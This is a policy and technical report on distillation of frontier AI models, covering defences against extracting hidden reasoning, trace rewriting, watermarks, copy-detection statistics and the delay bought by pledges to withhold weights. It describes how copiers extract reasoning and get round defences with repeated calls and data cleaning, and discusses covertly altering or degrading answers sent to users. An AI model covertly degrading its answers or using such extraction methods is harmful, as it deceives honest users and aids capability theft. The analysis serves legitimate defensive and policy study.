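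Even at a 0.9% success rate, a network that could make unlimited attempts would eventually collect many traces. A seller can prevent this by banning accounts after a few failures.

Google has reported one campaign against Gemini but does not seem to have published a comparable before-and-after measurement of its defences.

The distillers may have moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. IBTimes UK cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the report's sources, they turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had tightened its defences and OpenAI's API was easier to exploit. The sources are anonymous, no published records confirm the story, and neither OpenAI nor the two Chinese developers had confirmed it when IBTimes UK published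 its article.

OpenAI's test makes the story more plausible, because extraction often succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. If the story is right, some of the fall Anthropic measured came from distillers moving to another seller, and the total reasoning they obtained fell by less than 90%.

### How strong are these defences now?

Before October it was reasonable to call the sellers' technical defences weak. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called them "necessary, but insufficient" and argued for government help. The summer's campaigns support that view.

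That judgement still holds for rate limits and most identity checks, but no longer for the protection of hidden reasoning on the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two companies, measuring in different ways, report that extraction has become at least ten times harder. Both have an interest in reporting success, but they also accepted lost revenue or technical trouble for customers to achieve it, so some improvement is very likely real. It is much less certain that the improvement will last, because distillers have had only weeks to respond.

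The rest of what a customer can buy is almost as exposed as before. Customers must be able to read Claude's programs, explanations and verdicts on a student model's attempts, or they would have no reason to pay for them. Such verdicts were enough to improve Hong and colleagues' student model. Sellers could still alter or mark this text, but their only other way to protect it is to find the accounts that collect it. Neither company has published how much of this collection it now stops.

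Better defences also cannot recover what distillers have already taken. Anthropic says Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a government body, assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber work. Anthropic's classifier might make a successor harder to build, but anyone can already download GLM-5.3.

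## Can answers be altered so that they do not teach, or marked so that copying can be proved?

A seller that cannot find every copier can still change the answers it sends out. It can try to write answers that help a reader but teach little to a student model trained on them. It can also put a mark in its answers, which the student will pick up, and use the mark to prove that the student was trained on them. Only the first approach could keep a capability from spreading, because a mark helps only after the copying has happened, usually once the student's weights are public.

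### Rewriting the reasoning

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, cut a student's score on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, from 57.7% to 8.6% without making the teacher's answers less accurate. Their method has three steps:

1. The teacher answers a question as usual, writing out its reasoning and a final answer.
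2. A second model rewrites the reasoning but keeps the final answer.
3. The customer receives only the rewritten version.

The simplest instruction for the second step is to make the reasoning unhelpful for distillation. To find a better one, the researchers used another language model to generate instructions over five rounds. They scored each instruction by using it to rewrite 100 arithmetic solutions, training three small models on the results and measuring how much accuracy those models lost. The best-scoring instruction was to use obscure, formal and highly technical language that a non-specialist would struggle to follow.

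In the main experiment, the teacher's accuracy went up because the rewriter, a much larger model, corrected some of its mistakes. A company selling its best model has no better model to use as the rewriter, so the last two rows of the table, where the rewriter and teacher are about the same size, are a fairer guide to what it could expect.

| Teacher's size (weights) | Rewriter's size (weights) | Teacher's accuracy before and after rewriting | Student trained on original reasoning | Student trained on rewritten reasoning |
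|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 120 billion | 88.8%, 91.6% | 57.7% | 8.6% |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 88.8%, 89.3% | 57.7% | 23.6% |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 88.8%, 88.1% | 57.7% | 30.2% |
| 120 billion | 120 billion | 93.5%, 93.3% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

Even there, the student lost 27 to 35 points. A student trained only on the final answers scored 5.2%, so the strongest rewriting protected the teacher almost as well as deleting the reasoning, and customers still received an explanation.

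However, that explanation may not help them much. Someone using a model to learn algebra needs clear steps as much as a copier does, and the instruction is to write unclear ones. Ma and colleagues had a language model rate 150 traces, and its rating for readability fell only from 3.96 to 3.73 out of 5. They did not report asking people to rate the traces. The seller would also have to pay for a second model to process every answer.

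It is unclear why the method works. When the researchers prompted the teacher to write in the obscure style from the start, the student did almost as well as with ordinary reasoning. The small teacher may not have followed the instruction, or rewriting may drop steps as well as change the vocabulary. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, and Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences fail once the student is trained with reinforcement learning. Rewriting would do little against a copier who uses the teacher only to grade the student's attempts, because a grade contains no reasoning to obscure.

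### Nine simpler defences

Milder changes did much less in *DistillGuard*, which tested nine settings. Three paraphrased the teacher's answers with increasing freedom, three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of them with plausible wrong ones, one removed the working, and two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. Each setting had three tests, and only one of the 27 results showed much protection, a drop in the student's mathematics score when the working was removed. In the other 26, the student kept at least 93% of the score it reached without any defence.

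The table gives the strongest setting of each kind. Its last column shows how accurate the teacher's mathematics answers still were when customers received them.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Customers' mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Freest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | about 72% |
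| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | about 60% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | about 68% |

The 12.6% is odd, because deleting the working after the teacher has finished should not change the teacher's result. The deletion may often have damaged the final answer too. If so, the student trained partly on broken answers, and the one apparent success is weaker evidence about the value of reasoning than it seems.

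The failures are also limited evidence, because even the unaltered answers had not improved this student's mathematics or programming, so there was no gain for a defence to remove. Only its conversation had improved, and with just 5% wrong answers its conversation rating ended at 7.84, below its starting point of 8.04. That might be a real effect, but a small model, the same one the student was built on, did the marking, and it covered only 80 questions.

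Ma and colleagues used students with much more to learn, including the small Llama model that Allouah and colleagues also trained. Their rewriter was also instructed to make the reasoning hard to follow, whereas the paraphraser in *DistillGuard* had to keep the meaning and correctness of each answer. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A model can probably learn from an explanation that a person can easily follow, so a seller that makes its explanations less useful for training will tend to make them less useful to people too.

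Paraphrasing had the worst trade-off of the nine. It barely hurt the student model's programming, but it lowered the pass rate of the programs customers received by 9% to 12%, apparently because the paraphraser introduced errors into working code.

### Judging a defence by the copier it can stop

Libon and colleagues argue that a figure for the student's loss means little without a description of the copier. They describe the copier by how many calls it can make, how many distinct prompts it has, and what the API lets it send and receive. They assume no limit on what the copier does on its own computers, since the seller cannot impose one.

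Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, a method that nudges the teacher towards words that should harm a student trained on them. In the original evaluation, the method at moderate strength seemed to reduce the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%, but the copier was allowed only one call per prompt and could not clean the data. When they allowed simple cleaning and two calls per prompt, the student regained most of its lost accuracy at the three mildest settings. Adding one ordinary API option, which some sellers offer and others have withdrawn, restored nearly all of it at the stronger settings too.

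A fair test of altered answers should allow a copier at least as many calls per question as the defence forces on honest customers, because a copier can ask again too. If altered answers are correct only 70% of the time and attempts are independent, a customer who keeps asking until the answer is correct will need 1/0.7, or about 1.4, calls per question on average. The copier's allowance should rise if stronger alterations make more answers wrong.

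Most published evaluations, including *DistillGuard*, assume a copier that asks each question once and trains on the answer. Their results are therefore closer to an upper limit on a defence's effect than to its likely effect against a large company. Ma and colleagues also tested two more determined copiers, and neither recovered the lost accuracy. This is encouraging, but others have more motive to break a defence than the researchers who designed it. Libon and colleagues warn that a seller or regulator who trusts an untested defence may be worse off than one with no defence, because they may stop looking for something better.

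### Altering answers without telling the customer

Altering every answer makes the service worse for every customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering only the answers that go to suspected copiers. Some alteration already happens. Libon and colleagues cite a blogger's analysis of leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to that analysis, Anthropic's API could silently add descriptions of invented software tools to a session. A developer that trained a model on records of such sessions might teach it about tools that do not exist.

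Anthropic has also announced limits, invisible to users, on using Claude Fable 5 for frontier model development. These apply whether or not the user is collecting the model's answers as training data. By contrast, customers can see when Anthropic blocks an attempt to extract Claude's reasoning.

The main objection to hidden measures is that honest users cannot tell when they are affected. A blocked customer can complain, rephrase the request or go to another seller, but one who gets a weakened answer may blame the model or their own idea, or may not notice at all. In the earlier classifier example, with one extraction attempt in every 1,000 requests, a seller that altered answers instead of blocking requests would send about half of the altered answers to honest users.

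Deliberately wrong answers would probably hurt honest customers more than copiers. A copier can discard answers that fail an automatic check, but an honest customer often asks because they don't know the answer. Researchers who test models for safety can look like distillers because they send many systematic prompts. If a seller secretly degraded the answers it gave them, the researchers would publish measurements of a model that ordinary customers do not use.

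If a seller visibly blocks a request, a copier learns that the seller has recognised it and can try different ones. That is a reasonable argument for hiding how detection works, but a weak one for sending people errors they cannot spot. A hidden change that leaves the answer correct, as a good watermark does, is much easier to defend.

### Watermarks that pass into the student

A watermark is a pattern that a seller deliberately adds to a model's text. In a common design, the seller uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose part of the vocabulary, often half, as a new "green list" for each token, and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but a student model that trains on enough of this text learns a faint preference for the same tokens.

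Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, turn that preference into a test. The seller gives the suspect model n passages and measures g, the average probability that it gives to green tokens. For a model with no connection to the key, g should be close to 0.5 if half the vocabulary is green. The seller then calculates

p = exp( −2n(g − 0.5)² ),

which is an upper limit on the chance that an unconnected model would score this high. With 10,000 passages, an average of 0.51 gives a p-value of 0.14, which is no proof of anything. An average of 0.52 gives 0.0003. If the suspect's weights are public, the seller can read the probabilities directly, whereas for a closed suspect it has to estimate them from sampled text.

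The trouble with a green list is that it favours odd words as much as natural ones. Take the earlier example, in which the next word was "snow" with probability 0.7, "ice" with 0.2 and "parade" with 0.1. If "snow" and "parade" are green, the ordinary method gives both the same boost. Xu and colleagues instead use a small stand-in for the student to estimate the probability q(v) of each token v, and adjust v in proportion to

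q(v) · (1 − G) if v is green, and −q(v) · G if it is not,

where G is the total probability of the green tokens, here 0.8. "Snow" gets 0.14, "parade" only 0.02 and "ice" −0.16. The change is largest for words the student was likely to write anyway, which it also learns most readily. At equal teacher accuracy on GSM8K, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary one 0.09.

A strong mark still makes the teacher much less accurate. In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was 52% with their marking method and 47% with the ordinary one. The same teacher scored 88.8% without a mark in Ma's experiments, though on a slightly different version of the test. A seller could hardly mark every customer's answers this strongly, so it would probably mark only those sent to suspicious accounts. But the mark fades as the marked share of the student's training data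 falls, and a copier may collect answers through many accounts that the seller never suspected.

Ma and colleagues also tried planting a meaningless fact. Their rewriter inserted the statement "x137 = 666" into 10% of the reasoning traces, and they later asked suspect models to complete "x137 =". With 20 questions per model, they detected at least 99% of the students that had trained on the marked traces, for all three types of student, and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the others. With five questions, detection fell to 55% for one of the three types. The mark hardly affects the teacher's accuracy, but customers may notice the irrelevant statement. It also works only while the copier does not know what to look for.

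A habit can also serve as a mark. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) had a teacher end its answers with a follow-up question, then trained students with about a billion weights on those answers. Students built on Google's Gemma asked follow-up questions at 88.9% of the teacher's rate, those built on OLMo at 80.9% and those built on Qwen at 45.2%. Twenty people who tried versions of the teacher with different marks rated them about as highly as the unmarked version. However, a habit is weaker evidence against a particular company than a secret code, because many chatbots ask follow-up questions without having learned to do so from a rival.

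### Detection without a planted mark

A seller that never marked its answers can still look for traces of its model's style. The obvious approach is to check how well the suspect predicts the teacher's text, but some text is easy for any model to predict. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* solves this by comparing the suspect with an earlier model from the same line:

score = (earlier model's average loss on the teacher's text) − (suspect's average loss on it).

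Suppose the earlier model's loss was 0.9 on teacher A's text and 1.3 on teacher B's, and the suspect's losses are 0.8 and 1.0. The suspect has improved by 0.1 on A's text and by 0.3 on B's, which suggests that B is the source, even though the suspect's loss is lower on A's text.

The method picked the right teacher for all 19 students the researchers had trained. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for six distilled models released by DeepSeek and one from another group. Those tests assumed that the true teacher was on the list. An investigator would first need to know whether there was a teacher at all, and this proved much harder to determine. When the researchers set their threshold without any examples from the teacher in question, only 60.5% of their verdicts were correct. When the true teacher was not on the list, they wrongly picked another model in 5 of 19 cases.

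The method also depends on the teacher's reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they never identified it as the teacher. If a seller hides its model's reasoning, outside inspectors would therefore need the seller's help. The seller has the original traces, but a student may have learned from summaries or reconstructions that read quite differently.

The researchers applied the method to the disputed question of whether DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's o1. Compared with an older and much smaller DeepSeek model, R1 leaned most towards o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. R1 also favoured the unusual characters that o1 tends to use, as did students the researchers had trained on o1's outputs. This is some evidence that o1's text reached R1, and it is more direct than the release dates or the fact that V3 calls itself ChatGPT. But the researchers call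 the result preliminary. QwQ-32B-Preview may itself have learned from o1, the two DeepSeek models differ in many other ways, and o1's text could have reached R1 through web pages or licensed data. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the project.

Their test of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight models, shows how easily such results can mislead. The closest matches for GPT-OSS-120B were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. The resemblance could equally arise because all three models learned from o1, so it does not prove that OpenAI distilled DeepSeek. The researchers also had no suitable earlier model to compare GPT-OSS with.

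### From a score to a p-value

A score shows which teacher a model resembles most, but to accuse someone of copying, one also needs to know roughly how often a model not trained on that teacher would score as high. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a preliminary study for a computer-security conference, estimate this using "shadow" models whose training history they know. They trained 50 on the reasoning of a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and another 50 without the teacher, on reference answers to the same questions. All the shadow and suspect models started from Llama-3.2-3B.

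They then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. One question says very little, because the two groups overlap almost completely. For each question, the researchers therefore calculated how much better the suspect's result fitted the first group than the second, and added up the logarithms of these ratios. On the totals, the groups separated perfectly. The p-value comes from a simple ranking:

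p = (1 + number of independent shadows that score at least as high as the suspect) / (number of independent shadows + 1).

If none of the 50 scores as high, p is 1/51, just under 0.02. If one does, p is 2/51, or about 0.04. At the 0.02 level, the test flagged every distilled suspect and none of the independent ones.

The result is good, but the question was narrow. The innocent models had all learned from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning. Most developers now train on reasoning from some model, often their own, so a realistic innocent suspect might look far more like the teacher than these did. The test also assumes that the developer trained the suspect in the same way as the shadow models, and that the seller's logs contain questions the developer trained on.

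### When an inspector tests many models

The effect of a 2% false positive rate depends on how many of the tested models are not copies. Suppose an inspector checks 200 open-weight models against one teacher with a test that catches every copy and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| Models actually distilled from the teacher | Correct flags | Expected false flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
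| 20 of 200 | 20 | 3.6 | 85% |
| 10 of 200 | 10 | 3.8 | 72% |
| 2 of 200 | 2 | 4.0 | 34% |

In the last row, about two in three accusations would be false. The inspector would have a 98% chance of wrongly flagging at least one model. Checking the same 200 models against ten teachers would take 2,000 tests and produce up to about 40 false flags.

The inspector could demand stronger evidence by requiring a p-value of 0.00025 or less for each of 200 models, which would keep the chance of even one false flag below 5%. With the method of Chen and Du, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of independent shadows, so the inspector would need 3,999 of them. That may be feasible for a model with three billion weights, but hardly for one with hundreds of billions.

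A green-list watermark has no such floor, because the seller can test more passages. If the suspect's average is 0.52, about 10,400 passages are enough for the same p-value. A seller that expects to make accusations therefore has good reason to mark its answers in advance. For models whose answers it did not mark, it could use the cheaper statistical tests to decide which suspects to investigate, then look for account records that point to the same developer.

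### Large models, several teachers and the public web

Nobody has shown that these tests work on a leading model. Nearly all the student models in the controlled experiments have eight billion weights or fewer, and researchers fine-tuned them on one teacher's text shortly before testing. The accused developers' leading models are far larger and go through long reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. A larger model might absorb a mark more thoroughly, or the later training might remove it.

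Training on answers from several teachers is another untested case. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the accused companies draw on several American models, but *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* assumes at most one teacher. If a developer has one model rewrite another's answers, the researchers don't know which of the two their method would identify. When Chen and Du tried a simple version of this with paraphrased reasoning, they still flagged every student at the 0.05 level, but the scores moved towards those of the independent models.

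The public web may be the hardest problem for anyone who wants to prove misconduct, because a teacher's answers posted there can end up in a student's training data. A positive test shows that the teacher's text, or text much like it, influenced the student. It does not show that the developer opened a false account or knew the text was in its training data, so it could not rule out an explanation like the one DeepSeek gave for V3.

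A seller could narrow down where a model's training text came from by putting a different secret mark in the answers it sends to each suspicious network of accounts. If one network's mark later turned up in a published model, ordinary web pages would be a much less likely source, unless the network's customers had posted the answers online. The seller would still need other evidence to connect the model's developer to the accounts.

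## What does a pledge to withhold weights still achieve?

Contracts, account bans and altered answers can slow distillation through an API, but none reliably prevents it. A pledge to withhold weights is therefore unlikely to keep a capability out of public weights permanently. It can still delay that capability's public release, and the length of the delay is a fair measure of what the pledge achieves.

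### The pledge as a delay

Suppose a leading developer starts selling a new model today. If it also publishes the weights today, an equally capable open-weight model is available immediately. If it keeps the weights private and nobody distils the model, an outsider needs some time T to build and publish a comparable one. If outsiders can train on the model's answers, they need a shorter time, d. The pledge then delays a comparable open-weight model by d, and distillation has shortened the delay by T − d. For example, if T is nine months and d is four, the pledge achieves a delay of four months, five fewer than it would without distillation.

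Only the fastest outsider affects d. If one developer needs four months and another needs seven, d is four months, because everyone can download the faster developer's model.

The pledge accounts for all of d only if its members would otherwise have published their weights. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep the weights of their best models private for commercial reasons, so a promise from them would mostly guard against a change of plan. A pledge could change more at a developer that does publish, but even then it may not affect the lag. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) gives Ergo a score of 323 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its weights had already been public for almost four weeks. If Amazon had kept Ergo private, the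 highest-scoring model available for download would have been the same, though Ergo may be better at particular tasks.

### How long is the lag now?

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points.

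These figures are imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, which puts K2.6 at least five months behind. But Epoch's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put K2.6 behind GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and a score at the top would put it ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, then OpenAI's best public model. An average over several models is more reliable, but the four-month figure is still a rough estimate.

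*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), assesses the hacking skills of two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. From these results, it puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

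Raschka uses a slightly different measure, counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the day a closed model with at least the same score went on sale.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. By 3 December it had reached 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an average over time will be longer than the lag on release day.

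The measured gap also depends on the test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's other main index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

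All these lags reflect whatever help the open-weight developers got from distillation, so they are estimates of d. Most are measured from when a closed model went on sale, but Raschka points out that its developer may have reached the same score earlier with a private model.

### How long would it be without distillation?

Nobody has observed T, because every leading open-weight developer could have trained on closed models' answers, even if only on those posted on the public web. But there are some guesses about Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

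Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks Chinese developers' lag could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* cites an anonymous source for another guess, from inside DeepSeek. The South Korean broadcaster SBS gives the figure in its summary of that story, *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a third estimate, which covers every way of following closely behind American developers, including distillation, copying methods that others have already proved, buying the same training tasks, and espionage.

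| Estimate | Lag now | Lag without the help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, in Hindustan Times | 3 to 6 months | Almost double | Almost 3 to 6 months |
| Inside DeepSeek, in SBS | 3 to 6 months | 9 months | 3 to 6 months |
| ChinaTalk, all forms of following | 6 to 7 months | 13 to 14 months | About 7 months |

If these guesses are right, distillation removes between a third and two-thirds of the delay that a pledge would otherwise cause. But they are weak evidence, because neither Khan's method nor DeepSeek's is public and the three may not be independent. The DeepSeek estimate also concerns a complete block from now on. A developer that lost access today would keep the answers it had already collected, so it would fall behind more slowly than one that had never distilled. Sokhansanj wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything.

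Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese parent company ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result, Hindustan Times reports. This rough natural experiment supports the view that T is noticeably longer than d. But the article does not specify how far behind ByteDance fell, and Zhang may prefer this explanation for weak models to one that reflects worse on the company.

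The American sellers' crackdown since September could provide a better test. If distillation matters as much as Khan thinks, the lag should grow in 2027. So far the evidence is mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag in Raschka's list, but Moonshot trained it on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release, VOA reports. But new American limits on overseas computing took effect the same month, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) treats both the limits and the crackdown as threats to Chinese developers. A longer lag next year would not by itself show which had caused it.

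### Is a few months worth having?

AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for people who defend computer systems. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download comparable ones.

This depends heavily on the defenders. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious software flaws, and an open-weight model will later let attackers find the same ones.

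| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Flaws left after 4 months (d) | Flaws left after 9 months (T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 656 | 387 |
| 30% | 240 | 40 |

Defenders gain from the delay only if they fix flaws during it. Those who fix 30% a month remove 760 in the first four months, so losing five months to distillation leaves attackers only 200 more flaws to use. For slower defenders, the figure is 269.

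Four months would help much less against a danger that takes years to prepare for, such as a new disease that requires a vaccine. The delay still gives the leading developer time to discover an unexpected danger and withdraw the model before a copier has finished collecting answers. Withdrawing the model would not recover the answers already sold, but the developer could not withdraw it at all after publishing the weights.

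The delay also applies to every new model, so public weights stay a few months behind as long as the pledge holds and the lag stays the same. But for any one capability, the pledge only affects how soon public weights have it. The pledge also doesn't help against someone who can get the same harmful assistance from the closed model, so its value depends on the seller's safeguards.

For cybersecurity, a delay of a few months is probably worth a moderate sacrifice by the leading developers, because defenders can do a lot in that time. The case for that sacrifice is weaker where defences take years to build.

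### Who has to join?

Because distillation is possible, a pledge to withhold weights has to include developers who can reach the frontier by training on a leading model's answers, as well as those who can reach it by themselves.

How long a pledge to withhold weights delays access depends on when the first capable developer publishes its weights. Economists have studied similar problems since 1983, when Jack Hirshleifer described public goods that depend on the weakest contributor. In his example, each citizen of a low-lying island builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so building higher than that elsewhere makes nobody safer.

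In a hypothetical industry, five developers can reach the frontier alone, and all five join the pledge. Seven others would need at least 12 months by themselves, but by distilling they can publish comparable models after 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9 and 11 months. The table assumes that the seven join the pledge in order, fastest first.

| Copiers that have joined | Delay that the pledge buys |
|---|---|
| None | 4 months |
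| 1 | 5 months |
| 2 | 6 months |
| 3 | 6 months |
| 4 | 8 months |
| 5 | 9 months |
| 6 | 11 months |
| All 7 | Until a new developer catches up |

Every developer that could build such a model independently has joined, yet the pledge delays publication by only four months. If the fastest copier also joined, the delay would grow by one month. Persuading the six slowest copiers instead would add nothing, because the fastest would still publish after four months.

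A larger group is also harder to hold together. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of joining and keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 77% for five developers and 54% for twelve. Real decisions would not be independent, since one departure could prompt others.

Copying also changes the original five's reasons to join the pledge. Suppose one of them values each month of delay at 1 unit, and values the users and outside contributors it would lose by keeping its weights private at 6 units. If it refuses to join, it publishes at once and the delay is zero.

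| Situation | Value of the delay | Cost of joining | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy, and the delay is 12 months | 12 | 6 | +6 |
| Seven outsiders can copy, and the delay is 4 months | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| The four fastest copiers join, and the delay is 8 months | 8 | 6 | +2 |

The developer cares as much about safety in the second row as in the first, but the pledge now achieves too little to justify what the developer gives up by keeping it. The developer may also have to give up more. Just Security points out that closed developers expect to recover their spending by selling abilities that rivals lack, and a free copy undermines this. A member that had hoped to win users with open weights would also lose those users to the outsider. Members would give up less, however, if the pledge let them publish as soon as someone else had released a comparable model.

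The third row suggests a minimum-participation condition: the pledge would bind nobody until enough developers, or certain named ones, had joined. The developer in the example could then sign without the risk of holding back for only four months. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, has written about such conditions in environmental agreements. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for instance, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals.

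Such a threshold would work poorly for weights. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so countries with two-thirds of consumption can prevent much of it even if the rest do nothing, but developers with two-thirds of the AI market might achieve no delay. A condition that named the fastest copiers would work better, although the list would soon go out of date.

Naming a developer does not give it a reason to join, either. Suppose one of the copiers also values a month of delay at 1 unit, but would lose 15 units by withholding weights, because free models are its main way of winning users. Joining would leave it worse off even if the delay rose to 12 months. If it stays out, it benefits from the four months of delay that the others' restraint provides, loses nothing, and then has the best open-weight model on the market. If the pledge required all twelve developers to join, this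 one could block it. Barrett's early work on treaties similarly found that voluntary agreements tend to attract many members mainly when cooperation adds little.

Developers that sell closed models also depend on whichever of them has the weakest defences against distillation. Chinese developers have turned to Google's latest Gemini models since Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. If one seller's model is nearly as good as the others' and its answers are easier to collect, the others' defences will lengthen d only slightly.

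### Copiers need chips and engineers

Seven copiers may be too many for the hypothetical example, because access to answers does not make a company capable of building a leading model. Hindustan Times says that American developers now spend more than half of their computing on methods related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024. A copier has to do much of that work on its own chips. According to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%. Even Anthropic, which blames distillation for keeping Chinese developers close, says that a shortage of computing power is what limits them.

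This objection is right that a pledge does not need thousands of members, because very few of the companies that can buy Claude's answers could use them to build a rival. Tighter limits on chips might leave even fewer able to do so. The limits would affect developers unequally because, according to VOA, Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its processors.

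But one capable copier is enough to end the delay, and several already exist. Chip limits would probably lengthen both T and d, which helps the pledge whether or not distillation continues. They would restore the months lost to distillation only if they slowed copiers more than they slowed independent developers.

### Pledges on weights, deployment and training

A copier also needs the leading developer to keep selling access to its models. A pledge that covers only weights doesn't prevent this, because its signatories continue to train new models and sell their answers. They could instead promise not to deploy, or not to train, a model above some level. Distillation undermines these promises less, because copiers would have no answers from such models to train on.

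Suppose that leaders finish a model but hold it back for h months before selling access. Copiers cannot start until then, so they publish a comparable model h + d months after the leaders finished theirs. An outsider working alone still needs T months. Comparable weights therefore become public after whichever is shorter, h + d or T. With a d of four months and a T of nine:

| Months held back before sale | Comparable weights are public after |
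|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months |
| 3 | 7 months |
| 5 | 9 months |
| 12 | 9 months |

Once leaders hold a model back for five months (T − d), copying no longer shortens the delay, so holding it back longer gains nothing. In the last row, an outsider publishes three months before the leaders sell anything. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion about the American lead. If following closely is worth six months to Chinese developers, and American companies hold their models back for six months, the Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from.

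No distillation attempts have been reported against Anthropic's restricted Mythos models, which is weak evidence that restricting access prevents distillation. But the leading developers would lose revenue while they held a model back, and every other seller with a comparable model would have to hold it back too. A deployment pledge also would not slow the leaders' own progress, since they could keep training new models and using them internally.

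A pledge to pause training would leave copiers with no stronger model to learn from. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but cannot keep going without it. The comparison assumes that Chinese developers depend almost entirely on American models. If they don't, a pause would give them time to overtake American developers.

Suppose the leaders gain 12 points a year on some index and a copier trails them by four months. The leaders then stop training for a year. The copier reaches their level within four months through distillation, then has to continue alone for the remaining eight. It ends the year 4 points ahead if it can gain 6 points a year alone, or 8 points ahead if it can gain 12. If the leaders had instead slowed to 6 points a year, the copier that could gain only 6 alone would not have passed them.

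tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore argue that the current lag is a poor guide for anyone who wants the leaders to slow down. They ask how large the gap would be if American developers did so, which depends on how much of the Chinese developers' ability comes from their own chips, staff and data. The rest comes from smuggled chips, distillation and other American sources. According to CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, China stays about six to eight months behind by becoming more reliant on American technology. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing or on automated AI research would cost American companies part of their lead but probably not all of it.

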